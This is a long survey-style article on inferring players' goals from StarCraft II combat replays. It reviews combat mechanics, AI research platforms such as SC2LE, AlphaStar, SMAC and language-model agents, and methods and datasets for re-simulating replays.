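# Inferring goals from StarCraft II combat replays

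## StarCraft II battles and the problem of inferring goals

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game that Blizzard Entertainment released in 2010 as the sequel to StarCraft (1998). Two players each build a base and an army on a shared map and try to destroy one another. Professionals play it in tournaments, and the game can save every match as a replay, a file it can use to reproduce both players' actions. Goal recognition is the area of artificial intelligence research that tries to infer what someone wants to achieve from what they do. Battles in StarCraft II replays could be used to test goal recognition methods, because the opponent sees an army move but not the commands behind the movement, while the replay contains those commands. No published study appears to have inferred players' goals in battle from professional replays and tested those inferences. Existing work covers parts of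 this task, some of it on StarCraft II and much of it on StarCraft: Brood War, the 1998 game with its expansion.

### The game

In a standard two-player match, as Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) describe it in *StarCraft II*, each player gathers minerals and gas, constructs production buildings, raises an army and wins by eliminating all of the opponent's buildings. A match lasts from a few minutes to an hour. Players often concede well before the last building falls, as Robertson and Watson (2014) note in *A Review of Real-Time Strategy Game AI*, a survey centred on Brood War. Players act simultaneously, and may issue as many commands as they can physically enter. The engine advances in small steps called game loops, at 22.4 per second at competitive speed.

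Each player chooses one of three races before the match. Lorthioir (2021), in *Plan and Goal Recognition with Application to Real-Time Strategy Games*, a thesis on Brood War, describes Protoss units as powerful and expensive, Zerg units as weak, cheap and numerous, and Terran units as in between. The same rough contrast holds in StarCraft II. All three races need workers to collect the resources that pay for everything else, but a player who buys more workers has fewer soldiers for the next few minutes.

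Fog of war hides most of this from the opponent. A player sees enemy units only where their own side has vision, and has to send out scouts to learn more. *Esports World Model Dataset* (Ma, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which includes 190 professional StarCraft II games from 2025 and 2026, describes what stays in a player's record when vision is lost. An enemy building may stay as a snapshot of its last-seen type and position, without its current health, and the snapshot can remain after the building is destroyed. Mobile units that move back into the fog disappear from the record.

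Players divide the skills of the game into "macro" and "micro". Macromanagement covers large-scale decisions about the economy, production, and which army to build and when. Micromanagement is the moment-to-moment control of individual units or small groups in a fight. The two call for different kinds of inference. In Lorthioir's thesis, a player's plan is which buildings they will construct and in what order, and it unfolds over minutes. A goal in a battle may last a few seconds and has to be inferred from small movements.

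### What happens in a fight

In *Combat Models for RTS Games*, Uriarte and Ontañón (2016) represent a Brood War unit in combat by its type, position, hit points, shield and energy. The type fixes the unit's maximum hit points, weapon damage and cooldown, the time between attacks. Position and weapon range determine which enemies it can hit. A unit dies when its hit points reach zero. Protoss units also have shields, which an attacker must wear down first and which grow back after a lull in the fighting. StarCraft II uses the same quantities.

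A unit with one hit point left deals as much damage as an unhurt one. Players therefore use focus fire, ordering several units to attack one enemy until it dies before moving on to the next. Suppose five units, each dealing 10 damage per volley, face five enemies with 50 hit points each, and both sides fire at the same moments. If all five units attack the same target, one enemy dies with every volley, and the enemies fire 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 shots in total. If each unit attacks a different target, all five enemies survive until the fifth volley and fire 25 shots. This count ignores the attackers' own losses, which would widen the gap. Focusing too many units on one target causes overkill, which *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) defines as inflicting more damage than a kill requires. In this example, a sixth unit firing at the same target would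 waste its shot.

Choosing targets well is hard even in a simplified model of combat. Uriarte and Ontañón treat a fight as an abstract game in which units don't move and each one only chooses whom to attack. Finding the best strategy in such games is PSPACE-hard, which means that no known method solves large cases exactly in reasonable time. Expert players therefore cannot be playing perfectly. They use practised approximations, and anyone inferring goals from their behaviour has to allow for that.

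Kiting exploits the cooldown: a ranged unit that has just fired cannot fire again for a moment, so it loses nothing by using that moment to walk away from an enemy that has to come close to strike. It then turns, fires and walks away again. *Neuroevolution for RTS Micro* (2018) describes kiting as a technique for speedy ranged units against slower melee units. Speed matters because a fast pursuer closes the gap each time the shooter stops. A related technique is to pull a single damaged unit out of the line, let the enemy turn to other targets, and send it back in. Players call this dancing, according to the *Micro (StarCraft)* page of Liquipedia, the players' encyclopedia for StarCraft II.

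In Blizzard's *Game Guide*, Nebu advises players to retreat towards defensive structures, allied armies or reinforcements whenever they are not going to win a battle.

Players control all this through orders. They select one or more units by clicking or dragging a box, then give the selection a command. A move order sends units to a point. An attack-move order does the same, but the units attack every enemy they meet on the way. An attack order targets a single enemy. Units told to hold position stand still and fire only at enemies that come within range. Players can also queue orders for units to carry out in sequence. Units without a current order follow simple built-in rules. For example, an idle soldier fights back when attacked.

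A soldier that turns and shoots may therefore be following a new command, following an attack-move order from ten seconds ago, or acting without any command. Some visible movement isn't what any player intended. Nebu warns that a group sent against one enemy can waste time wandering, because the units block each other's paths while each looks for a clear shot. An opponent could mistake this for a flanking manoeuvre.

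### Replays and actions per minute

A replay is a list of both players' commands, which the game engine can run again to re-create the match. *StarCraftImage* (2024), which presents a dataset built from StarCraft II replays, explains that this works because the game is almost entirely deterministic. The remaining randomness is mainly in weapon speed and the order in which the engine updates units, and Vinyals and colleagues remove or reduce it by fixing the random seed.

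A StarCraft II match can be replayed from either player's perspective. Ma and colleagues replayed each game once per player with the fog of war on, and recorded what that player's side could observe. In one encounter between a Protoss and a Zerg player, both records contain the same Archon and the same Immortal, two heavy Protoss units, with matching positions, health and shields. Only the Protoss player's record shows that these two units have orders to attack, and it includes two more Immortals that the Zerg player could not see.

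Human players usually perform 30 to 300 actions per minute (APM), and professionals often spike above 500, according to Vinyals and colleagues. At 500 APM, a ten-second skirmish can contain over eighty actions. APM includes selecting units and repeating orders, so it is a better measure of hand speed than of the number of decisions.

### Order, plan, goal, intent and reward

In a small battle, eight marines, the basic Terran riflemen, meet a group of zealots, Protoss infantry that fight hand to hand. The marines turn and walk back the way they came. Nebu's guide describes three manoeuvres that begin like this.

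| Reading | Goal | Plan | Order at this moment | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleeing | The marines survive | Run to a bunker and shelter there | Move back | They pass up safe shots |
| Kiting | The zealots die at little cost in marines | Step back during the cooldown, turn, fire, repeat | Move back | They turn as soon as they can fire |
| Luring | The zealots come within range of hidden siege tanks | Retreat slowly enough to keep the chase going | Move back | They wait, or fire, when the zealots lose interest |

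An order is a command to a unit, as the game stores it. Recorded orders are attractive as targets for a model to predict because the replay contains them, but the order here is the same in every row, so it does not distinguish the three readings. A goal is the state of affairs the player is trying to bring about. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (Maynard, Duhamel and Kabanza, 2019) defines a plan as a sequence of actions that achieves a goal. Kiting is strictly a plan, and it can serve more than one goal. The player might be stepping and firing to kill the zealots or only to delay them until help arrives.

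Intent is the least clearly defined of these terms. *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition* (Van-Horenbeke and Peer, 2021) reports that several authors advise against using it because its meaning varies between fields and even within one. Maynard and colleagues treat an intention as a commitment to executing a plan. Similarly, intent here means the goal together with the course of action the player has chosen to reach it. For example, a player who wants the marines to live but has not yet decided where they should run has a goal but no intent.

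In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where the reward is a number researchers choose. Vinyals and colleagues offer two versions for StarCraft II. One gives +1, 0 or −1 at the end of the match for a win, tie or loss. The other follows the running Blizzard score, which adds up a player's resources, upgrades, units and buildings. Samvelyan and colleagues, whose test scenarios isolate small battles, by default reward damage dealt and enemies killed, with a bonus for victory. A reward puts a value on every outcome, including how many marines a dead zealot is worth, whereas a goal picks out one outcome without specifying what losses are acceptable to reach it. The reward can even fall temporarily while a player's plan is working. For example, when a Terran player sacrifices two marines to draw the zealots into the tanks' range, the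 Blizzard score drops even though everything is going as intended.

### The inference problem

The task can now be put exactly. Write *G* = {*g*₁, …, *g*ₙ} for a list of possible goals and *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ for the visible movements up to time *t*. The model must return a probability for each goal given those movements,

P(*g*ᵢ | *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ), with the *n* probabilities summing to 1,

and revise the answer as *t* advances. In the marine scene, the three readings might start out nearly level. If the marines then turn and fire the instant their cooldown ends, fleeing should lose ground, while luring stays alive, because bait also has to shoot now and then.

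*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent formal version of the problem, which has four parts: a description of how the world works, a starting state, a finite set of candidate goals and an ordered sequence of observed actions. Other work, such as *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026), adds a prior probability for each goal and updates it using Bayes' rule. Gusmão and colleagues also tested an established recogniser on four standard planning puzzles with about fourteen candidate goals on average. It included the true goal in its answer 45% of the time when it saw a random tenth of the actions, and 99% of the time when it saw them all. These puzzles are easier than a battle because the observed actions are always accurate and already labelled. A StarCraft II opponent sees only units moving and has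 to guess the commands as well as the goal.

Battles are also difficult by most of the criteria Van-Horenbeke and Peer use to classify recognition problems. The opponent sees only part of the map, must infer the player's goal during the fight, and faces a player with every reason to mislead. An analyst with the replay can see the whole map and how the fight ends, but the deception is still in the data. Lorthioir observes that most methods take the list of candidate goals, *G*, as given, and considers this unrealistic in many cases. If the player's real goal is missing from *G*, these methods still divide all the probability among the wrong goals.

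### Why use a game, and what the game gives away

StarCraft II appeals to researchers partly for practical reasons. Robertson and Watson point out that video games provide a complex environment with little of the mess and expense of physical equipment. Vinyals and colleagues add that StarCraft II has a clear measure of success, runs the same way in any laboratory, and was designed to be difficult for human players, so researchers cannot quietly tune the challenge to suit their own algorithm. For goal recognition, the replays matter most. They give exact positions, health and commands at every game loop, whereas people who study pedestrians or drivers have to estimate positions from sensors. The players have practised for years and the engine applies the same rules on every run, but a replay does not record what the players were thinking.

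In a professional StarCraft II match, an observer can safely assume from the start that both players want to win. Most goal-recognition problems provide no such knowledge. In a typical benchmark, an agent crosses a map towards one of several destinations, and the only unknown is which one. In StarCraft II, the unknowns are the smaller goals that help a player win, such as killing the healers, saving the marines or holding the ramp for another twenty seconds.

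Van-Horenbeke and Peer illustrate this kind of nesting with a trip to the bakery, which is a goal for someone leaving the house but a step for someone who wants bread. Similarly, killing a healer is a goal relative to the shots that kill it and a step relative to the battle. A researcher has to specify the level of goal before asking a model to infer it, or two correct answers at different levels will seem to disagree.

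Knowing that a player ultimately wants to win doesn't narrow down their possible immediate goals much, since almost any behaviour can be of some use towards winning. The clearest example is harassment, which Liquipedia describes as using small, fast groups to strike at gaps in the defence while avoiding the main army. Such raids rarely win a match outright, but they can force the opponent to spend resources on static defences or keep soldiers at home. A raid may achieve its purpose even if every raiding unit dies, so the result of a fight is weak evidence of what either player wanted from it.

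## How StarCraft II has been used in AI research

Most AI research on StarCraft II has aimed to build programs that win. This work has produced software for reading replays, models of human play and several kinds of artificial player. A study of goals in battle can use all of these, although they were built for other purposes.

### The StarCraft II Learning Environment

In 2017, Blizzard and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind released the StarCraft II Learning Environment (SC2LE), which lets a program start a match, receive observations, issue commands and step through replays.

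Vinyals and colleagues modelled the main interface on the way people play. A program receives grids called feature layers instead of the picture on a player's monitor. Each layer shows one property, such as unit type, owner, hit points or visibility. One set of layers covers the area under the player's camera in detail, and a coarser set covers the whole map. To act, the program selects units, picks one of about 300 functions and supplies its arguments, such as a point to move to.

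A second interface, the raw interface, has no camera. It lists the type, owner, coordinates and health of every unit not hidden by the fog of war, and accepts commands for individual units. Vinyals and colleagues note that using it in a match against people would count as cheating, because no human can see all their units at once. That objection matters less to someone studying goals, who needs to know which marine turned back and when. The feature layers are still useful for working out what the player was looking at when they gave an order.

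SC2LE also came with seven mini-games, small maps that each exercise one part of the game. In DefeatRoaches, nine marines face four roaches, armoured Zerg units, and both sides receive reinforcements whenever the marines win. The program gains 10 points for each roach killed and loses 1 for each marine killed. This scoring sets how many of their own units a player should be willing to trade for one of the enemy's, which is unknown in a professional replay. A researcher could record play on this map and check whether a model can infer the ten-to-one rate from the recordings.

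Inferring players' goals from replays would probably be hard because players with the same reward can differ widely in skill. A Grandmaster, a player in StarCraft II's top league, averaged 215 points, one of DeepMind's game testers averaged 41, and the best neural networks averaged about 100. A model that assumes skilled play might attribute the tester's low score to caring less about keeping marines alive, rather than to being worse at it.

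In the full game, none of the networks that learned by trial and error beat the easiest built-in opponent. The most successful one avoided losing by lifting its Terran buildings off the ground, out of the enemy's reach, until time ran out.

Vinyals and colleagues also trained networks on 800,000 replays of ranked games. The players ranged from casual to professional, and fewer than 1% of the replays were at Masters level, the league below Grandmaster. Each network had to predict a player's next action and the eventual winner from what that player could see at a single moment. The best network picked the right type of action 38% of the time, and had it among its top five guesses 88% of the time. It correctly predicted where on the screen the player would click about 10% of the time. Its predictions of the winner were no better than chance in the first two minutes, but 65% were correct by the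 fifteenth minute.

These were early baselines, and the networks had no memory of earlier moments. Predicting players' actions is also a limited way to infer their goals. The most common action in the replays, at 43% of the total, was moving the camera, so a network can improve its score by predicting where players look while learning little about what they want from a fight.

### AlphaStar

Two years later, DeepMind's AlphaStar became the first program to reach Grandmaster. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, as

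π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *z*),

the probability of taking action *a*ₜ given everything the program has observed and done so far, *s*ₜ, and a statistic *z* that summarises a human player's strategy. The statistic has two parts. One is the order in which the player made their first 20 units and buildings. The other lists the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that were present at some point in the game.

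This makes *z* something like a recorded intention, and AlphaStar shows that a single network can play differently depending on which intention it receives. But *z* describes what a player produced. It can show that a player built flying units early, but not whether they sent those units across the map to kill workers or to draw the enemy army home.

AlphaStar's training had two stages. In the first, it learned by behaviour cloning, which means predicting the action a human took in each situation. It trained on 971,000 replays from players in the top 22%, and after this stage it ranked above 84% of human players.

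AlphaStar's second stage of training was reinforcement learning. The main reward was the result of the match, with nothing for winning a fight along the way. To keep the program close to human play, the researchers penalised it for straying from the cloned agent's choices, and in some games rewarded it for following a *z* taken from a human replay. In a smaller test on one map, agents trained without any human data reached a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for those that used it in all these ways.

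A program that only plays against itself can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, because it learns to beat its latest version and forgets how to beat older ones. To prevent this, DeepMind trained a league of agents with different roles. Main agents were trained to beat all the others, including frozen copies of past players. Main exploiters were trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters to find weaknesses in the league as a whole. Twelve agents trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen players.

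The final agents played anonymously on Blizzard's public servers and ranked above 99.8% of active players with all three races. In DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a summary for general readers, the professional Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer credits the program with "strategies and a style that are entirely its own", which is a reason to be cautious about using the final agent to interpret human players. The cloned agent from the first stage is a better model of what people do, although it was much weaker.

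### The dispute over AlphaStar's speed and view

In December 2018, before the Grandmaster result, a version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. Many players objected that it had won through inhuman speed and by seeing the whole map at once.

DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar performed fewer actions per minute (APM) than its opponents. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 APM and MaNa averaged 270. In their busiest five seconds, AlphaStar reached a rate of 495 APM and MaNa reached 615. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) found that MaNa's peak came early in the game, when he was switching back and forth between workers and a building without giving any new commands. AlphaStar's peak came in a decisive battle, and most of it was precise control of individual units.

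Korzekwa then measured peak APM in 15 other professional replays. In combat, players typically peaked at 200 to 350 APM, and none clearly exceeded 450, excluding economic commands and repeated clicks. AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat on 14 occasions. The figures are rough because Korzekwa judged by eye which moments counted as combat. Still, the gap is wide enough to support the conclusion that speed substantially influenced the matches.

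AlphaStar's view of the map probably mattered too, because it could control units in several places without using actions to move a camera. MaNa beat a version that had to move one, but that version had also trained for less time, so the effect of the camera can't be separated from the effect of shorter training.

DeepMind tightened the limits for the Grandmaster version, which used a camera, reacted with a delay, and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Each action could count as up to three in the game's APM figure, so the cap still allowed bursts of almost 800 APM in principle, but the system's actual peaks were well below those of its human opponents. Wünsch, who advised on the limits and co-wrote the paper, thought the result felt fair. Korzekwa's objection still applies to part of the evidence, because the published comparison covers whole games, and human peaks often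 come from holding down a key outside combat.

The dispute matters for inferring goals because a program that can steer a dozen units separately has options in a fight that a human doesn't. A human player who leaves wounded units in the line may not care about saving them, or may not have had time to pull them out. A model fitted to AlphaStar's play would underestimate the chance that the player didn't have time.

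### Learning only from recorded games

AlphaStar needed an enormous number of new games during training, whereas in offline reinforcement learning a program learns only from a fixed set of recorded games. Mathieu and colleagues introduced a benchmark for offline reinforcement learning in *StarCraft II Unplugged* (2021), with a selection of Blizzard's replays of human games, shared tools and rules for evaluation. They published an expanded version as *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023).

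The benchmark compares behaviour cloning with methods that try to improve on the humans in the data. The most successful methods in the 2021 version first estimated the recorded player's chance of winning from each position if they kept playing the same way. These methods then shifted the policy once towards actions that did better than this estimate. The resulting agents won more than 90% of games against AlphaStar's earlier cloned agent.

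Cloning estimates what a player would do, while the improved agents estimate what the player should have done to win. Comparing the two could help someone studying goals. A player who passes up a move that would have raised their chances of winning may have made a mistake, misjudged what was hidden by the fog of war, or been pursuing a goal the model doesn't account for. The benchmark can't distinguish these explanations, because it scores agents by how well they play.

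### Small fights with a learner for every unit

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which Samvelyan and colleagues released in 2019, covers only combat, without bases or economies. Each unit on one side is a separate learner that sees only its own surroundings and chooses whether to move, stop or attack an enemy in range. All the units share one reward, so they have to learn to cooperate. SMAC has become a standard test for this kind of learning. In November 2026, *MASTARS*, a method for generating extra training data, used both SMAC and its second version.

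In the original SMAC, every attempt at a scenario begins with the same units in the same places, so a team can succeed partly by memorising a sequence of moves. Ellis and colleagues addressed this in 2022 with SMACv2, which randomises the unit types and starting positions. In both versions, a script built into the game controls the enemy.

SMAC looks at first like an ideal source of battles for testing goal recognition, since the fights are short, numerous and easy to reproduce. But they differ from professional battles in ways that matter here:

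- A professional chooses when to fight and can leave. In SMAC the fight has already begun, and there is no base to defend or retreat to.
- Professionals adapt to what they think the opponent is planning, and try to mislead them. A scripted enemy does neither.
- One professional directs a whole army with one mouse and one pair of eyes. A SMAC team has as many decision-makers as it has units.
- In SMAC the goal is always to destroy the enemy, so a model that gave this answer every time would always be right.

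Random starting positions reduce memorisation but don't remove any of the four differences. SMAC is more useful for studying micromanagement, such as whether a group of units has learned to focus its fire, than for studying why a player would want to fight.

### Language models as players

Since about 2023, researchers have also used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to play StarCraft II. Much of this work uses TextStarCraft II, an interface that describes the game in text and accepts high-level commands, such as building a structure or attacking. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (Wu and Hu, 2026) says the interface deliberately moves away from micromanagement. Wu and Hu's agent, which retrieves actions from stored winning games, won 75% of its games against the built-in AI at level 5 with one model, and at most 30% at level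 6.

The built-in AI has ten levels. The top three get extra resources or vision, so level 7, called Elite, is the strongest fair opponent. It still plays far below professional standard. DeepMind (2019), announcing the first version of AlphaStar, put Elite at around gold level, the third lowest of the seven human leagues. AlphaStar's cloned agent beat Elite in 95% of games.

Ahn, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy*, built a hierarchy of language models called HIMA. Several small models, each trained on a different style of professional play, generate plans for the next three minutes, and a larger model combines these into one. Playing Protoss against Zerg, HIMA won 82% of 50 games at level 7. Playing Terran, it won at most 10% of games at that level. The researchers attribute this to the greater micromanagement that Terran requires.

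In HIMA's training data, each sequence of actions by professional players comes with a written reason, which GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, produced afterwards from the recorded actions. These reasons look valuable for studying goals, but they are inferences about the players' intent rather than the players' own explanations, and HIMA's wins do not show that they are correct.

In *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict what a player will observe after a given action. Their agent proposes an action, uses the model to simulate the result, and revises its choice. Such a model could also help explain a player's behaviour by showing what the player could have expected an action to achieve.

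### JEV-Star

*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) divides the work between two models. JEV, a commercial model with a median response time of 0.42 seconds, picks one action at a time from a list of legal options. GPT-6, a much slower OpenAI model, writes a plan about once a minute. The plan sets economic targets, reserves resources for future purchases and specifies whether the army should attack or hold back. The surrounding software enforces parts of the plan, for instance by hiding cheap purchases while the player saves for a new base.

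On its own, JEV played one full game, against level 2, and reached the 20-minute limit without winning. It kept spending its minerals on small purchases and never saved the 400 it needed for a second base. It also ordered five attacks and reversed each within two seconds. With GPT-6's plans, the system won all four of its games at levels 5 to 7, including two at level 7, and made no such reversals. It lost its one game at level 8. The wins are less of a milestone than the paper suggests, because HIMA had already won most of its level 7 games in the same match-up, Protoss against Zerg. Ma and colleagues also improved other parts of the system between the two versions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of planning.

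Small battles went much worse. On 35 maps from SMAC-Hard, a variant of SMAC with more varied enemy scripts, the full system won 7 of 105 fights and destroyed 38% of the enemy on average, while JEV alone won 3 and destroyed 17%. One reason for the losses visible in the logs is that the system rarely kited, which means moving a unit away from nearby melee enemies while its weapon recharges. In 930 decisions where a unit had the need and the room to do this, it stepped away only 63 times and carried on attacking 794 times.

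JEV-Star is useful for studying goals because it records plans. In one level 7 game, GPT-6 switched the army to an attack posture at 7:32, and the software sent 24 attack orders a second later. A researcher could hide the plan and test whether a model can infer the attack from the movements alone. The record needs careful interpretation, though, because actions can differ from plans. In the same game, the plan called for a new base at around 19 workers, but JEV ordered it at 22. The battle plans also included advice on when ranged units should reposition, but the units seldom stepped back. An observer could correctly describe the units as standing and fighting but wrongly infer that this was the plan.

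### Programs written by language models

A language model can also write a program that plays the game without the model. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents a description of StarCraft II, access to the raw interface and an empty file. They then tested the programs on maps the agents had not seen. Three programs by GPT-6 Astra won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 games against the built-in opponent's hardest level, where it cheats. Programs by Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, won no games at that level.

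In one of these tests, a program won only just before the time limit, and the coding agent investigated why. The army had orders to attack, but the program had no enemy buildings in its memory, so the units wandered around the map. The order was clear from the code, but someone watching the game would have had little reason to guess it.

*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) is a similar benchmark for Brood War. McPheeters gave each language model one hour to write a Protoss program and tested the results mainly against programs written by people. GPT-6 Astra again came first, but its programs won only 7% of their games against the three strongest human-written ones. Human-written programs are a harder test than the game's built-in AI, although the short time limit also holds the models back.

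### What the scores leave out

Almost all of this work measures how often a program wins, and the other measures have similar limitations. A network could correctly predict the order given to the retreating marines in the earlier example without distinguishing between fleeing, kiting and luring. JEV-Star reports the share of enemies destroyed, which is a suitable measure only when the goal is to destroy them. Some raids and delaying actions have other goals.

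None of these projects tested whether a model could infer a player's goal in a particular battle. Such a test needs evidence of that goal from a source other than the units' movements. JEV-Star's plans and the source code of hand-written bots provide some, but only for artificial players.

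## From replay file to battle record

To study goals in professional matches, a researcher first has to rerun each match from its replay to recover what happened on the map, then divide it into separate battles. Both steps can remove evidence of what the players wanted, and one published method of selecting battles discards most retreats.

### What a replay file contains

*SC2EGSet* (Białecki, Jakubowska and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of tournament matches, lists three streams of events in a StarCraft II replay. Game events are the players' commands, selections, camera movements and changes to control groups, which are sets of units assigned to a number key. Message events are the chat. Tracker events are a partial log of the results of the players' actions, such as when each unit appeared and died, some unit positions, and figures on each player's economy.

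The replay file leaves out most positions, the units' moment-to-moment health, and the rules of the game. *What is in a Replay?*, a guide to the replay-reading library sc2reader, explains that a replay lists the files it depends on, including the map and the current patch, but doesn't contain them. A marine's range and damage come from those files.

Software can decode, or parse, the event streams without starting the game. Blizzard's decoder, s2protocol, handles files from every retail version, according to its documentation (*S2 Protocol*). *SC2Tools* (Białecki, Białecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of programs built on this approach. They unpack a tournament's folders, check and decode each replay, optionally replace players' names with codes, and write the results to files that machine-learning software can load.

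Parsed files are enough for studying economies or hand speed, but not fights. Ferenczi, Newbury and colleagues (2024) point out in *Carefully Structured Compression* that these files lack most of the game's state, which only replaying the match can recover. A parsed file could show that a player ordered eight marines to move to a point and that three of them died soon afterwards. It wouldn't show how close enemy zealots were when the player gave the order, or whether the marines were ready to fire.

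### Running the match again

To recover the missing state, the game engine re-simulates the match while another program repeatedly requests the units' positions, health and other attributes.

A replay has to be run in the version of the engine in which the match was played. Blizzard sometimes adjusts unit strengths, and a small change can alter the result of an early fight, after which the recorded commands no longer fit the situation. *STARDATA* (Lin, Gehring and colleagues, 2017), which presents a Brood War dataset, describes a typical case in which a player loses a battle because the units' strengths have changed, then keeps trying to control an army that no longer exists. Milder errors could be worse for goal recognition, because the replay might look like an ordinary match between players with strange motives.

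Robertson and Watson (2014), in *An Improved Dataset and Extraction Process for Starcraft AI*, compared the units in 7,660 Brood War replay files with the units that appeared when they ran the files. They found invalid units in 3,751 replays, almost half, and discarded the 3,083 in which more than 1% of units were invalid.

To build the Esports World Model Dataset, Ma and colleagues loaded each StarCraft II replay in the matching version of the game. *AlphaStar Unplugged* uses only games from versions 4.8.2 to 4.9.2, which span two sets of balance changes that the researchers judged small enough to ignore. Older versions can be awkward to run. In a thread on Blizzard's forum, *Previous version of the game replay cannot be watched*, players reported that version 5.0.13 could not open earlier replays without a workaround.

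Even an accurate re-simulation can fail to distinguish a player's commands from what units did automatically. The programming interface that researchers use for Brood War reports changes in units' orders, but not the player's commands. A soldier that automatically attacks a nearby enemy can therefore look as if its player told it to. Robertson and Watson solved this by parsing each file for the commands and re-simulating it for the game state. The parsed file still doesn't show which members of a control group have died, so some commands appear to go to dead units.

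Ma and colleagues store both the player's commands and each unit's current orders. This lets a researcher check whether the marines turned back because of a new command or were still carrying out an old one.

### How often to record the state

Ferenczi and colleagues needed 47 seconds to re-simulate and convert one replay of median length on a 16-core computer. When they ran 16 copies of the program at once, each replay took 87 seconds, so one finished every 5.4 seconds on average. Converting Blizzard's replay pack for version 4.9.2 took about a month and produced a terabyte of data.

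Ferenczi and colleagues group the data by attribute and then by unit, so that all of one unit's positions are stored together. A building's position becomes a long run of identical numbers, which compresses well. The files would have been about ten times larger in the format used for *AlphaStar Unplugged*, which stores the whole state of the game one moment at a time.

Another way to save space is to record the state less often, but this can hide micromanagement. In *A Dataset for StarCraft AI & an Example of Armies Clustering*, Synnaeve and Bessière (2012) recorded the positions of Brood War units every 100 frames, or about every four seconds. A ranged unit could fire, step back and fire again between two records, and the data would show only that it had moved a little. Robertson and Watson recorded changes once a second, which they considered enough for anything except precise micromanagement.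 They also tried recording four times as often during attacks, but left this out of the final dataset because it roughly doubled the storage. Lin and colleagues recorded every third frame, or eight times a second, which turned 5.5 GB of replays into 365 GB of compressed data.

*AlphaStar Unplugged* and Ferenczi and colleagues record the state only when a player acts. An average game in *AlphaStar Unplugged* lasts about 15,000 game loops, and this method makes the record twelve times shorter. The method suits behaviour cloning because it captures the situation at every decision. But leaving units alone can also be informative. A player who lets the marines stand and shoot for two seconds may be satisfied with how the fight is going, and the record omits those two seconds. The two players also act at different moments, so their records contain states from different times.

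A record of every game loop avoids these problems. Ma and colleagues provide one and assign each action to the interval between two successive observations.

### Following units through the fog

The engine gives every unit a number, called a tag, which lets a researcher follow one wounded marine as it leaves the line and returns. Without tags, it would be hard to know whether the same marine had come back or a different one had arrived. Tags also link the two players' records, as long as both come from the same version of the engine. In a check of 13 games, Ma and colleagues used tags to match 5.2 million records of visible enemy units to the owners' records of the same units.

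Recording each match once per player, with the fog of war on, lets a researcher give the model only what the opponent could observe. Robertson and Watson note that earlier work almost always ignored visibility, which made predicting a player's strategy much easier. In the 13 games, an average of about 10% of a player's units were visible to the opponent at any time. The share is probably higher in a battle, because this average includes workers and soldiers far from any enemy.

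A player's record includes visible enemy units outside the camera's view, so it contains more than the player noticed. The dataset also stores the camera's position, so a researcher can check whether the opponent was looking at the marines when they turned back.

### Choosing a dataset

Public StarCraft II replays come mainly from tournaments and the ladder, Blizzard's online ranking system. Each ladder player has a matchmaking rating, which runs from roughly 0 to 7,000. Wu, Zhang and Huang (2017) turned an early batch of ladder replays into *MSC*, a dataset for macromanagement research. Białecki and colleagues released their tournament data both as original replays, in SC2ReSet, and as parsed files, in SC2EGSet.

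| Dataset | Games | Players | Period | What it records about units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blizzard's ladder replays | About 20 million | All levels; *AlphaStar Unplugged* uses 1.4 million games by the top 22% | Many game versions; *AlphaStar Unplugged* uses 4.8.2 to 4.9.2 | Little until someone runs the replays |
| MSC, from Wu and colleagues | 36,619 | Ladder players, with a very low minimum rating | Published in 2017 | Totals and coarse maps, sampled every 8 game loops |
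| SC2EGSet, from Białecki and colleagues | 17,895 | Tournament players | 2016–2022 | Births, deaths and some positions |
| SC2ReSet | The replays behind SC2EGSet | Tournament players | 2016–2022 | Little until someone runs the replays |
| Esports World Model Dataset, from Ma and colleagues | 2,320 | 190 professional games, 2,076 ladder games and 54 without a label | Published in October 2026; professional games from 2025 and 2026 | Position, health, shields and energy of each observed unit at every game loop, with orders for the player's own units |

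Blizzard's collection is by far the largest, but its replays are anonymous, so researchers can't study how one player's habits carry over from match to match. DeepMind released the software for processing its selection but not the processed data.

MSC is poorly suited to studying battles. Wu and colleagues reduced each moment to a list of totals and a stack of 64 × 64 grids, which don't identify individual units. They labelled only constructing buildings, training units, researching technologies and upgrading buildings as actions, so a retreat doesn't count as one. They also removed games shorter than 10,000 game loops, about seven and a half minutes, which excludes many early attacks. They describe the remaining players as relatively professional, but required only 10 actions per minute and a rating of 1,000. The ladder replays that Vinyals and colleagues used averaged 153 actions per minute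 and a rating of 3,789.

The Esports World Model Dataset is the best of these for micromanagement. It records individual units at every game loop, separates commands from current orders, and includes what each player could observe. Its ladder games are of a high standard, with a median rating of 5,464. The records take up 144 GB and can be used without the 4.9 TB of video. The main weakness is that the dataset has only 190 professional games, from three tournaments. A researcher could train a model on the ladder games and keep the professional ones for testing.

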